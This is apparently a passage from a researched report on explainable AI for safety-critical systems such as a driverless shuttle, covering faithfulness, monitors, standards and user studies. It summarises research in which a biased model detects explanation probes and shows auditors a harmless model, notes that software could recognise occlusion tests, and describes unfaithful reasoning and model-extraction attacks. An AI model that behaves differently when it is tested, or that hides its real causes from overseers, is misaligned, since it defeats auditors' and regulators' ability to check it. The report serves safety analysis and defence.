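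Each doubling in size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues also found that the smallest models did worst. Explanations by the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 misled all the predictors in 15.1 percent of cases, compared with 7.4 percent for the 32-billion-parameter version. Among the large commercial models, size made no clear difference.

Instructions can make a small model's explanation look better than it is. When Kalyvas and colleagues told the models to identify the key evidence before editing, the edits became smaller and matched human judgement better but changed the verdict less often. A developer who adjusts the shuttle's instructions until its explanations satisfy test passengers could cause the same problem without noticing.

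In the hint tests, size explained almost none of the difference between models. A 7-billion-parameter model acknowledged 56.9 percent of influential hints, and a 32-billion-parameter model 56.3 percent. A small model's written reasoning may even be a better guide to how it reaches its answer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes probes that read a model's final answer from its activations while it is still writing its reasoning. In the largest model, the probe could read the answer early on, so much of the later text may have played no part in reaching it. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy rose sharply only in the second half, which suggests that the model was still working out its answer as it wrote.

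None of these experiments involved driving, and Alpamayo-1.5 writes one sentence rather than a long chain of thought, so the percentages don't apply to it. The general risk still applies, because its developers also trained it on explanations that other models wrote. A developer could adapt the hint test by adding an irrelevant object, such as a brightly coloured poster, to the camera images and finding scenes in which it changes the trajectory. The car's acknowledgement rate would be the share of those scenes in which the text mentions the object.

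### Explanations designed to deceive

Models can omit a cause without anyone intending it, but an owner can also arrange the omission. Slack and colleagues demonstrated this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). LIME and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, both rely on altered inputs. Many of these look unlike real data, so a program can learn to recognise them. Slack and colleagues hid a biased model behind such a detector:

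output = biased model, if the input looks real

output = harmless model, if the input looks altered

One experiment, using data on criminal defendants, combined a biased model that decided on race alone with a harmless one. The explanation method LIME mostly received answers from the harmless model, so it named an irrelevant feature as the most important. SHAP, another explanation method, was harder to fool but could still be fooled.

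Later defences target the detector. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja generate altered inputs that resemble real data more closely, so that the detector can't easily tell the two apart. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) look for outputs that don't fit the model's normal behaviour on similar inputs. Both defences rely on somebody other than the model's owner running the explanation method. An owner who also supplies the explainer can commit a simpler fraud by having it leave out the embarrassing feature.

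The same trick is possible with camera images. Software on the shuttle could recognise the grey squares of an occlusion test and behave differently. An investigator can make this harder by replacing the asphalt patch with realistic road surface and not telling the manufacturer which edits to expect.

### When one fault affects both

Safety engineers have long dealt with a similar problem in backup systems. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for functional safety (keeping electrical and electronic malfunctions from causing unacceptable risk), defines a common-cause failure as the failure of two or more elements because of a single event or root cause. For example, a power cut can stop both the main computer and its backup.

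Suppose the shuttle's planner and its explainability unit each suffer a hardware fault on one trip in 10,000. If the faults are independent, both occur on the same trip once in 100 million trips:

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

But if 5 percent of the faults affect both parts, for example through a shared power supply, both fail together about once in 200,000 trips:

0.05 × 1/10,000 = 1/200,000

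That is 500 times as often, although each part is as reliable as before. Engineers call the proportion of faults that are shared the beta factor, and it is hard to estimate because shared faults are rare.

Freedom from interference means that a fault in one part cannot spread to another and violate a safety requirement. An explanation program would interfere if it overwrote the planner's memory or occupied the processor so long that braking came late. The one-way data link to the ethical black box guards against interference, but a faulty sensor still feeds the same wrong data to the robot and the box, which is a common-cause failure. Full independence requires protection against both interference and common-cause failures.

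*The ZuSE-KI-Mobil AI Accelerator SoC* (Kempf, Hoefer and colleagues, 2023) describes protection against common hardware faults within one chip. The accelerator performs each protected calculation twice, several clock cycles apart. For the second run, it swaps neighbouring rows and columns of processing elements so different circuits do the work. The delay guards against a brief disturbance that would spoil two simultaneous calculations, and the swap exposes a permanently broken circuit. If the two results differ, the chip raises an alarm and doesn't store them. A separate pair of processor cores, called the safe island, manages the chip's safety features. These cores run in lockstep, meaning that both execute the same instructions and the chip compares them.

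Repeating every calculation would roughly halve the accelerator's speed, so the design can repeat only the calculations in layers where a fault is likely to change the network's prediction. That is sensible for braking, but it could leave an explanation unprotected, because a heatmap depends on values from many layers, and a fault that hardly affects the prediction might still alter the heatmap. A designer who wants reliable explanations would have to test separately how faults affect them.

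Running the network twice also can't catch a mistake that it learned in training. Both runs on the shuttle's image would find a stopped vehicle, and the chip would accept the matching results.

The SAFEXPLAIN project set out to combine explainable AI with functional safety in cars, trains and spacecraft. According to HiPEAC's *Explainable AI for systems with functional safety requirements*, the project produced a software architecture for using AI in safety-critical systems and tailored AI components to its three fields. It also developed an approach called explainability by design, which includes explanation methods from the start of a model's development, so engineers get explanations while they can still correct the training data or the design. This approach alone doesn't make the explanations independent, because a team that uses the same images to train a network and to check its explanations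 can miss the same gap both times.

### What an outside check can detect

Several checks are available, and each detects different faults:

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate explainer model with the same data | A reason that doesn't fit the recorded scene or behaviour | Errors in the recorded data |
| Separate hardware running the same network | A random fault in either chip | A mistake the network has learned |
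| Replay on another computer | A stated cause whose removal doesn't change the decision | A sensor fault that occurred before recording |
| Runtime comparison of text and trajectory | A stated manoeuvre that the car doesn't plan to make | A false reason for a manoeuvre that it does make |
| Cryptographic proof | An explanation that somebody altered or computed in a different way | A misleading explanation computed as specified |

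Only the runtime comparison is specific to devices that give explanations in words. Yu and colleagues built three versions of this comparison for Alpamayo-1.5 and tested them on the 100 pairs whose text they had judged reliable. In 26 of these pairs, the trajectory didn't match the manoeuvre stated in the text.

The simplest version translates the text and the trajectory into actions from a fixed list and checks that they match. The second has a language model rate how consistent the text is with the trajectory's coordinates. The third adds the car's position relative to its lane, which matters on bends. In one scene, the text from Alpamayo-1.5 described a nudge to the left around a bin, but the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's starting direction. The road curved right, and relative to the lane the car had moved from 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left of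 it. The text was correct, although the endpoint comparison by Manalu and colleagues would have counted it as a mismatch.

Yu and colleagues report accuracy as F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of inconsistencies that the monitor catches. A perfect monitor scores 1:

| Monitor | F1 |
|---|---|
| Fixed list of actions | 0.38 |
| Language model with coordinates | 0.56 to 0.62 |
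| Language model with lane position | 0.65 to 0.82 |

The best version, which used Claude Opus 5.5 as its judge, caught 21 of the 26 inconsistencies and wrongly flagged 4 of the 74 consistent pairs.

Inconsistent trajectories were more often unsafe (7 of 26) than consistent ones (2 of 74). The best monitor flagged all 7, but 18 of its 25 alarms were for safe trajectories. If the shuttle made an emergency stop at every alarm, it could injure more standing passengers than it protected. Requiring two alarms in a row would help. With a smaller judge, that rule raised the share of correct alarms from 58 to 88 percent, but it lowered the share of inconsistencies caught from 88 to 60 percent.

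Speed is also an obstacle. Alpamayo-1.5 makes a new plan every 100 milliseconds. With lane positions, a small language model running locally took about 30 seconds per check, and a larger one on a remote server took 3.75 seconds. A model that outputs only probabilities, also on a remote server, took 102 milliseconds, but it wrongly flagged 22 of the 74 consistent pairs. Checking only some of the plans might be enough, because consecutive plans overlap.

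The larger limitation is that people had already removed the unreliable third of the texts. Without that step, the monitor would accept a car braking for a vehicle that isn't there, as long as the car's text announced the braking. It would raise no alarm at the asphalt patch. Yu and colleagues also had one person label most of the pairs, and they tested the monitor on recorded plans, so its alarms never affected the driving.

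### Proving how an explanation was made

A digital signature can't show that the device computed an explanation properly. *ExpProof* (2025), by Yadav and colleagues, addresses this with a zero-knowledge proof, a method for proving that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret parts, in this case the network's weights.

The company first publishes a commitment, a sealed fingerprint of the network's weights that it can't later change. For each decision, it supplies the output, an explanation based on LIME, and a proof that both came from the committed network by the agreed procedure. The recipient checks the proof against the commitment. This stops the company from explaining a more presentable network than the one it uses, or from rerunning LIME's random sampling until it gets a flattering explanation. Checking a proof is fast, but creating one can take more than a minute even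 for a small network, so a shuttle could use such proofs after an incident but not for every frame.

The proof shows only that the calculation was carried out as specified. The company could commit to a network containing the hidden detector that Slack and colleagues built, and the proof would be valid even though LIME's explanation was misleading. An investigator would also need separate evidence that the input was the image the shuttle's camera took.

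### Independence costs access

An explainer that shares less with the decision system is less likely to repeat its faults, but it also has less information about the decision. Four designs for the shuttle show the range:

| Explainer | What it shares with the planner | What it can report at the asphalt patch |
|---|---|---|
| Program inside the planner | Camera, object list, chip and software | Braking scored highest because the list held a stopped vehicle |
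| Second chip with a copy of the object list | Camera and object list | The list held a stopped vehicle and the shuttle braked |
| Second chip with its own network | Camera | No vehicle in the lane, if its network interprets the image correctly |
| Roadside camera with its own computer | Nothing on board | The shuttle braked on an empty road |

The roadside system is the most independent, but it can't reveal the reason for the decision. The program inside the planner has access to the scores but cannot detect that the vehicle was not real. Mayne and colleagues found a similar drawback to independence in language models, where explanations from outside models were less useful for predicting a model's behavior than the model's own explanations.

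Separate equipment can also share weaknesses that aren't obvious. If two suppliers train their networks on the same public images, and those images contain few road repairs, both networks may mistake a patch of fresh asphalt for a vehicle. Two different kinds of sensor are safer in this case, because a laser scanner measures height and can detect that the patch is flat.

A designer can use both kinds of explainer. The internal program records the reason for a decision, and the independent one checks the facts behind that reason. If the internal program reports a stopped vehicle and the independent one reports an empty lane, the shuttle can respond by saving its camera images. An engineer can then investigate a specific error that neither report would have revealed alone.

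## Who needs an explanation and what should each person receive?

The explanation a device should provide depends mostly on what the recipient has to decide and how soon. An engineer can take a week to find out why the shuttle's two explainers disagree. A remote operator, who supervises the shuttle over a network link, may have half a minute to decide whether it can drive on, and a heatmap would waste that time.

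### Decisions and deadlines

The times in this table are rough estimates:

| Recipient | Decision | Time | Least information that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver supervising a car | Whether to take over | Seconds | The hazard the driver may have missed, or a warning that the car is near its limits |
| Remote operator | Whether to release the vehicle, hold it or send help | Seconds to minutes | What the software detected, whether the sensors disagree, live video |
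| Passenger | Whether to stay seated, get out or call for help | Seconds | Whether the stop was intended, and how to reach a person |
| Bystander | Whether to cross in front of the vehicle | Seconds | That nobody is driving, and whether the vehicle is giving way |
| Clinician | Whether to act on the AI's output | Seconds to minutes | The main readings behind it, any missing data, its confidence |
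| Patient | Whether to accept the treatment | Minutes to days | What the AI contributed, how reliable it is, who made the decision |
| Maintenance engineer | Whether to repair the device or return it to service | Hours | Which part failed, and whether it has failed before |
| Development engineer | What to change in the software or training data | Days to weeks | A record that can be replayed |
| Certifier | Whether to approve the device | Months | Test evidence from many decisions, including failures |
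| Accident investigator | What would prevent a repeat | Months | A full timeline, the software version, data from independent sources |
| Court | Who is liable | Months to years | A record with proof of its origin, and an expert to interpret it |
| Injured person | Whether to claim compensation | Weeks to years | A plain account of the cause, and a way to have it checked |

Even two drivers in the same situation may need different messages. Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in Automated Driving*, argue that the message should depend on what the driver has already seen. When a car slows for a pedestrian, an explanation only distracts a driver who is watching the pedestrian, but it may be critical to safety if the driver has missed them. A camera that tracks the driver's gaze could help the car distinguish the two cases, although people sometimes look at a hazard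 without noticing it. The framework is still a proposal. The team has analysed the spoken reasoning of 37 experienced drivers and plans to test the resulting explanations on passengers.

In hospitals, clinicians and the person responsible for the software's safety need different explanations. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes that explanations of single cases help clinicians judge an output, while summaries over many cases go into the hazard log, the list of known dangers that England's health service requires for such software. If a sepsis-warning AI began to rely on different readings from the ones its developers had validated, the summaries could reveal the change, but one patient's explanation probably would not. Gigiu illustrates the framework with a simulated sepsis system and has not tested it in a hospital.

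Maintenance and development engineers also need different explanations. Sheh and Monteath distinguish explanations of how a model used its inputs from those that also cover how training produced the model. The first kind is often enough for a maintenance engineer. The shuttle's developers need the second, because a shortage of road repairs in the training images would suggest where else the shuttle will brake unnecessarily.

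A certifier learns little from one decision and has to look for decisions the device should never make. A nuclear inspector could do this with the rover that Luckcuck and colleagues describe. Before the rover enters the store, the inspector could ask it "why can't you go there?" about forbidden places, such as a waypoint too close to a waste drum, and so check a whole list of safety rules.

### IEEE 7001 and its levels

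IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, has a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems. Winfield and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft. It defines transparency as honest information about the causes of a decision, in a form that is meaningful to its recipient. There are five groups of recipients: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with their expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale, starting at 0 for no transparency. The draft's levels for robots include these:

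| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A timed log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions |
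| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

Each of the investigators' levels includes the requirements of the levels below it. If the shuttle logged its planner's scores in the manufacturer's own format, it would stay at level 2, even though it recorded the reasons that level 4 requires. The investigators in the exoskeleton trial asked for the tools at level 5.

For the public, level 1 requires the system to identify itself as autonomous, and higher levels add information about the data it collects. Certifiers start with evidence of how the manufacturer tested the system, and may get source code and details of the training data at higher levels. Lawyers may also need evidence about the company, such as whether it assessed the ethical risks of its product.

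A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a robot with only a manual could comply. Winfield and colleagues therefore recommend stating the level for every group. Even then, the levels mostly show which features exist. A shuttle that falsely gave the litter bin as the cause would still have a "why" function, and an assessor would need a counterfactual test to detect the error.

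IEEE (2021) lists the final version, IEEE 7001-2021, as an active standard and offers it for free. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes five levels for every group, so the final text appears to fill the gap at level 5 for users.

### EASA's division between operation and analysis

EASA, the European aviation regulator, divides explanations by when people use them. Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on AI, published in March 2024, separates operational explainability from development and post-operations explainability. The first is for people such as pilots and air traffic controllers, as well as maintenance engineers who use an AI tool in their work. The second is for engineers, certifiers and investigators.

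An operational explanation should be clear, relevant to the task, suitably detailed, well timed and valid. If an AI system is about to lower an aircraft's landing gear, the crew should know beforehand, because the change affects how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, an explanation can wait until afterwards. Users should also be able to ask for more detail.

EASA distinguishes three uses of data recorded for later analysis. The operator monitors whether people use the system safely, the manufacturer looks for departures from expected behaviour, and official investigators reconstruct accidents. Only the investigators' data need a crash-protected recorder. EASA also notes that these official investigations are meant to prevent accidents, not to establish who was responsible. A court may therefore need evidence that the investigators had no reason to collect.

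Under Issue 2, no operational explanation is expected for fully autonomous flight, because there is no user to receive one. That would not suit the driverless shuttle, which still carries passengers. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 that covers operations with a remote user or no user. Consultation closed in August, and *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2026), written for a September conference, still describes Issue 3 as proposed.

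### NIST's four principles

NIST, the US standards institute, takes a more general approach. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out what an explainable system should do:

- **Explanation:** it supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended recipients can understand the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced its output.
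- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

Explanation accuracy is NIST's term for faithfulness.

The fourth principle is the hardest for the shuttle to meet. If its network gives the false vehicle a confidence of 0.90, a rule that reports only low confidence will not flag it. The shuttle also needs a check for scenes unlike its training data, or a second sensor to cross-check the detection. EASA asks for similar checks on inputs, outputs and confidence, and for a record of their results.

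NIST and IEEE both reject false explanations, even ones that are easy to understand. Phillips and colleagues allow a simple explanation to leave out detail, and the IEEE definition requires honesty. Sheh and Monteath suggest that an ordinary user of a service robot, for example, may be better served by an explanation that is easy to accept than by the true one, though they want forensic work to use the true reason. That is a poor rule for the shuttle, where the true reason is no harder to understand than the false one. A passenger may also become a witness or a claimant within hours, and a false message on the screen would then contradict the decision record.

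### One hard stop, five reports

Suppose the decision record for the shuttle's hard stop contains these entries:

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Time of detection | 08:41:07.3 |
| Camera network | Stopped vehicle 14 metres ahead, confidence 0.90 |
| Laser scanner | Nothing above the road surface at that position |
| Planner's scores | Brake 0.81, steer around 0.64 |
| Safety monitor | Braking approved 0.1 seconds after detection |
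| Brakes | Applied 0.3 seconds after detection |
| Speed | From 36 km/h to zero in 2 seconds |
| Remote commands | None |
| Software | Version 4.2 |

In the reports below, M marks a measurement made by the shuttle or in a later replay, I marks an inference from those measurements, and U marks something that can't be determined from the shuttle's data. For example, "The network detected a vehicle" is measured because the output is in the record, while "A vehicle was there" would be an inference, and in this case a false one.

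The passenger's screen, a few seconds after the stop:

> The shuttle stopped suddenly (M) because its software detected a vehicle ahead (I). The detection may be wrong (I). If anyone is hurt (U), press the red button to speak to an operator.

The remote operator's display, at the same time:

> The shuttle stopped in its lane from 36 km/h (M). The camera detected a stopped vehicle at 14 metres with confidence 0.90 (M), but the laser detected nothing there (M). The camera's detection was probably false (I). Injuries are unknown until the passengers are asked (U). The live video should be checked before the shuttle is released.

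The engineer's report, after a replay:

> Version 4.2 detected a stopped vehicle (M) and scored braking higher than steering, 0.81 to 0.64 (M). Confidence is 0.88 with only the asphalt patch visible (M), 0.85 with the patch removed (M) and 0.10 with both the patch and the tree's shadow removed (M). With both removed, the planner does not brake (M). Either the patch or the shadow alone can cause the false detection (I). The effect of other road repairs needs separate tests (U).

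The investigator's report:

> A false detection occurred at 08:41:07.3 (I). The safety monitor approved braking at 08:41:07.4 (M), the brakes were applied at 08:41:07.6 (M), and the shuttle was stationary at 08:41:09.6 (M). There was no remote command (M). The brakes worked as commanded (I), and the false detection caused the stop (I). The data do not show whether the passenger was holding a rail (U) or whether staff knew of earlier false stops here (U).

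The letter to the injured person:

> At 08:41 the shuttle braked from 36 km/h to a standstill in two seconds (M). No vehicle was in its way (I). The software mistook a road repair or a shadow for a vehicle (I). The shuttle did not record your fall, so its data cannot show exactly how you were hurt (U). We have kept the data, and an expert of your choice can examine them.

The passenger and the operator get their reports before anybody can run a replay, so those reports should be worded tentatively when sensor readings conflict. The letter can state the cause without hedging only after the engineer has tested it. The shuttle should also save the passenger's and operator's reports, because an investigator may need to know what people on board and in the control room had read when they acted.

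### Privacy and trade secrets

The shuttle's images show people who had nothing to do with the accident, and a view of the cabin could reveal who travels where and when. Blurring faces and number plates protects these people's privacy, but it also changes the pixels, so a replay on the blurred images might give a different result. The operating company can therefore release a blurred copy and keep the original for an expert who needs to replay the decision.

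Manufacturers also want to protect their source code, network weights and training data, which most recipients don't need. The injured person's letter contains no planner scores because they would not help that person decide anything. An expert may need the software to test the stated cause, and can run it under a confidentiality agreement or on the manufacturer's premises.

### How explanations help attackers

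An attacker can copy a model by sending it many inputs and training another model on the answers. Explanations make this cheaper. The simplest case is a linear model with n inputs:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

An attacker who sees only outputs needs n + 1 well-chosen queries to work out the n weights and b. The model's gradient is the list of weights, so an attacker who also receives a gradient explanation needs only one query. For a model with 1,000 inputs, that is one query instead of 1,001. *Cutpurse* (2026) credits earlier research with first demonstrating exact copying from gradients. Neural networks are harder to copy because their gradients change from input to input, but *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review, reports that explanations reduced the number of queries needed to copy other models too.

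A counterfactual explanation gives a small change that would have altered a model's decision, so it reveals where the decision flips. Suppose the shuttle's planner brakes for any object closer than 15 metres. An attacker using trial and error would need about ten queries to find that threshold to within 10 centimetres in a range of 100 metres, but one counterfactual explanation, "the shuttle would not have braked at 15 metres", reveals it. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) proves that such explanations allow efficient copying of decision trees and groups of trees. The readable planners that are easiest to explain may therefore also be easy to steal.

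*SoK* (2026), a survey of these attacks, cites an experiment on Adult, a standard dataset of census records. With 1,000 queries, the attackers built a copy that agreed with the original about 93 percent of the time, although they knew only how each feature was distributed on its own. The survey also points out that a more readable explanation does not always leak more, because leakage depends on how much it retains of the signal an attacker needs. Designers face a conflict because processing that hides this signal can also make the explanation less faithful.

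Attackers may want the training data rather than the model. A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular person's data were in the training set. If a medical AI was trained only on cancer patients, membership would reveal a diagnosis. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) notes that explanations can expose sensitive information about data as well as models, and *Cutpurse* cites work in which explanations made membership inference easier. The same work found that explanations help attackers construct inputs that fool a model. For a vehicle this could be the most serious risk, since somebody with a good copy of the model could take their time searching for a road marking that makes the shuttle brake or prevents it from braking.

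Much of this evidence comes from tabular data and simple models, and the attackers could usually make unlimited queries, so it does not show that anyone could copy a driving network from the messages on a passenger's screen.

### Tiered access

These risks are a reason to match the level of detail to the recipient instead of withholding explanations from everyone. A scheme for the shuttle might have four tiers:

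| Recipients | What they receive | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers and bystanders | A plain reason, and a notice of what the cameras record | No scores, and a limit on repeated questions |
| Remote operators and maintenance engineers | Detections, confidence, warnings and faults | Access only to the vehicles they work on |
| Injured person | The record of that event, with other people blurred | Proof of identity |
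| Development engineers, certifiers, investigators and appointed experts | Original images, software and replay tools | A log of every access, and confidentiality agreements |

EASA similarly says that people entitled to recorded data should get it in time, with the tools and documentation needed to read it. Without the tools and documentation, the shuttle's files would be of little use to the injured person's expert.

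A company can abuse the tiers by citing security to keep embarrassing evidence from the person it harmed. That argument is weak for a complex network, because the attackers in the census experiment needed 1,000 queries, while an injured person is asking about one event. A single record would give an attacker very little. Blurring faces or appointing a confidential expert can protect privacy and trade secrets, so neither concern justifies refusing the request.

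## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

A remote operator could read a correct explanation of why the shuttle braked and still release the vehicle at the wrong moment, and a passenger could find a false explanation reassuring. Researchers have tested explanations on drivers, passengers, clinicians and online volunteers. The results are mixed, partly because the experiments measured different things.

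### Trust, understanding, prediction and decisions

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people how much they would rely on a system. Understanding means the operator can correctly say what the shuttle braked for, and prediction means they can tell whether it will brake at the next road repair. Joint decision quality is how often the operator and the software together get the right answer. An explanation can improve one of these without improving the others. A friendly voice might raise trust without teaching the operator anything, and an operator who understands why the shuttle braked may not have time to act on it.

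Higher trust is a good result only if the system deserves it. Over-reliance means accepting a system's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Suppose the shuttle's software makes 100 recommendations to release the vehicle or hold it, and 80 of them are correct. With invented figures, explanations might have this effect on the operator:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
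|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted, out of 80 | 72 | 78 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected, out of 20 | 10 | 4 |
| All recommendations accepted, out of 100 | 82 | 94 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 82 | 82 |

The operator would probably report more trust on a questionnaire, but the decisions are no better. They may be more dangerous, because the operator now accepts 16 wrong recommendations instead of 10, and some of those could send the shuttle towards an obstacle.

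Explanations don't even raise trust very much. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2, which means explainability accounts for roughly 4 percent of the variation in trust. Two-thirds of the studies relied on surveys and questionnaires, so the figure is weak evidence of whether people trusted the right systems.

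*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) measured several of these outcomes together. Its explanation interfaces increased people's trust and sense of understanding, which partly accounted for greater over-reliance. Participants who trusted the AI more were less likely to reject its correct advice but more likely to accept its wrong advice, and the two effects cancelled out. Participants who did better on an objective test of which features mattered also made better decisions with the AI. Developers should therefore test what people have learned from an explanation, because asking whether they feel they understand it could be misleading.

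### When people can see how the model works

People can find a readable model easier to predict but harder to correct. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants saw its formula and others saw only its predictions, which were the same for everyone.

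People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they were no more likely than other participants to follow its predictions, even though the model was more accurate than they were. The last two apartments were unusual, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. In the first experiment, participants who could see the formula corrected these errors less than those who couldn't.

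The likely reason is information overload. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. Participants who saw the formula also corrected the model better in an experiment where they gave their own estimate before seeing the model. For the shuttle's operator, a short warning that the camera and the laser scanner disagree may therefore be more useful than a full list of the planner's scores.

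In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed a flaw in earlier experiments that had reported better decisions with explanations. The AI in those experiments was usually much more accurate than its users, so anything that persuaded them to agree with it would have improved their results. Bansal and colleagues used an AI about as accurate as its users. Across three tasks, 1,626 people judged the tone of beer reviews or book reviews, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test.

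On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. Together they reached 89 percent when the AI showed only its confidence, and 88 percent when it also highlighted the words behind its answer. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered people's accuracy on the beer reviews and the logic questions. They raised it by 5 percent on the book reviews, perhaps because most people could spot those mistakes on their own.

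Bansal and colleagues also tried an adaptive version that gave reasons for a second answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final accuracy didn't improve significantly. An operator who doubts the shuttle's recommendation still has to work out what to do instead.

### The missing feedback

More recent work suggests that many experiments gave people no chance to find out when the AI was reliable. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues combined 74 studies and found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Explanations did not change this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the same studies and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct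 answer after each case. The typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases.

Berger and colleagues compared each team with its better member, using a scale on which 1 is roughly the typical spread of results:

| Studies with explanations | Team compared with its better member | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

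The result without feedback is clearly negative. The positive result with feedback is based on only 24 measurements, and its interval includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback within the same experiment, so those with feedback may also have differed from the rest in other ways. However, the direction of the effect held when Berger and colleagues adjusted for study characteristics one at a time.

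This result does not show that the explanations improved the decisions, because it compares the team with its better member, not with the same team without explanations. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, participants learned after each review whether they had been right. They did better than either the AI or people alone, as Berger and colleagues would expect, but they did just as well when they saw the AI's confidence without an explanation.

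The shuttle's operator may rarely find out whether holding or releasing the vehicle was correct. The company could tell the operator the next day what the engineer's replay showed. This would be easy to try, and it would let operators learn which of the shuttle's explanations tend to accompany mistakes.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Medical training doesn't remove the problem. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Each was due to see two cases without AI predictions and six with them. In three of those six, the predictions were systematically biased. About half the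 clinicians also saw image-based explanations.

Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0 percent. The table gives the change from that baseline:

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 |
| Standard AI with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 |
| Biased AI with explanations | −9.1 |

The explanations plainly showed that something was wrong. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Yet they reduced the harm by only 2.3 points (interval −2.7 to 7.2), which could be chance. A modest benefit is possible, but even 7.2 points would not make up for the loss of 11.3.

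A clinician who sees a highlighted region still has to recognise it as bone, know that bone density is irrelevant to the diagnosis, and conclude that the model is unreliable. An operator who sees a heatmap of the shuttle's asphalt patch would have to do the same kind of reasoning in half a minute.

Other medical experiments look more favourable to explanations, though some could not have detected over-reliance. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, the AI's advice was always correct, so a participant who accepted everything would have scored best. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, cites a better test in which the advice was sometimes wrong. Clinicians who saw explanations did better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. This conflicts with the result from Jabbour and colleagues,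 perhaps partly because the studies used different kinds of explanation.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna et al., 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated AI explanations of medical images. Heatmaps and other feature attributions often improved clinicians' opinions of the AI, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Explanations based on similar examples or named concepts improved both opinions and decisions in several studies. Ud Din and colleagues call this evidence methodologically fragile and treat any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias.

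*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites research by Wysocki and colleagues in which explanations helped less experienced staff and helped people make sense of ambiguous cases. The explanations also took extra effort and could reinforce a mistaken first impression.

Showing a plain warning may sometimes be more useful than showing an explanation. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments with invented diseases and tissue samples, in which warnings made people less likely to adopt a biased AI's errors. A warning requires no access to the model's workings, but a clinician can't use it to identify which recommendations are wrong.

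### Drivers and passengers

Most of the driving experiments are small, and many measured drivers' feelings rather than safety. In *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014), 64 students drove a simulated car for about half an hour, and the car braked automatically in emergencies. Depending on their group, they heard "Car is braking", "Obstacle ahead", both in one sentence, or nothing.

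Students who heard only "Car is braking" ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 for those who also heard the reason. Koo and colleagues suggest that the announcement alone made drivers passive, as if the car had taken charge. Among students who did not hear "Car is braking", hearing the reason made no difference to how often they ran over the edge. The other five safety measures, including collisions, showed no significant differences, so this is weak evidence that reasons make driving safer. The combined message also left drivers feeling worst.

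Wang, in *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, found nearly the reverse with 39 drivers in a simulator. They preferred more information, but it may have slowed their response to hazards. In both experiments, drivers' preferences were a poor guide to safety, so a manufacturer that chooses messages by customer rating could pick a less safe one.

Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) tested explanations on real roads in *What and When to Explain?*. Passengers wore mixed-reality equipment that displayed what the car perceived, what it was attending to, or both, either constantly or only in risky traffic. Showing what the car perceived, even with no reason given for its actions, improved passengers' awareness of the situation and their ratings of trust, safety and usability without adding mental effort.

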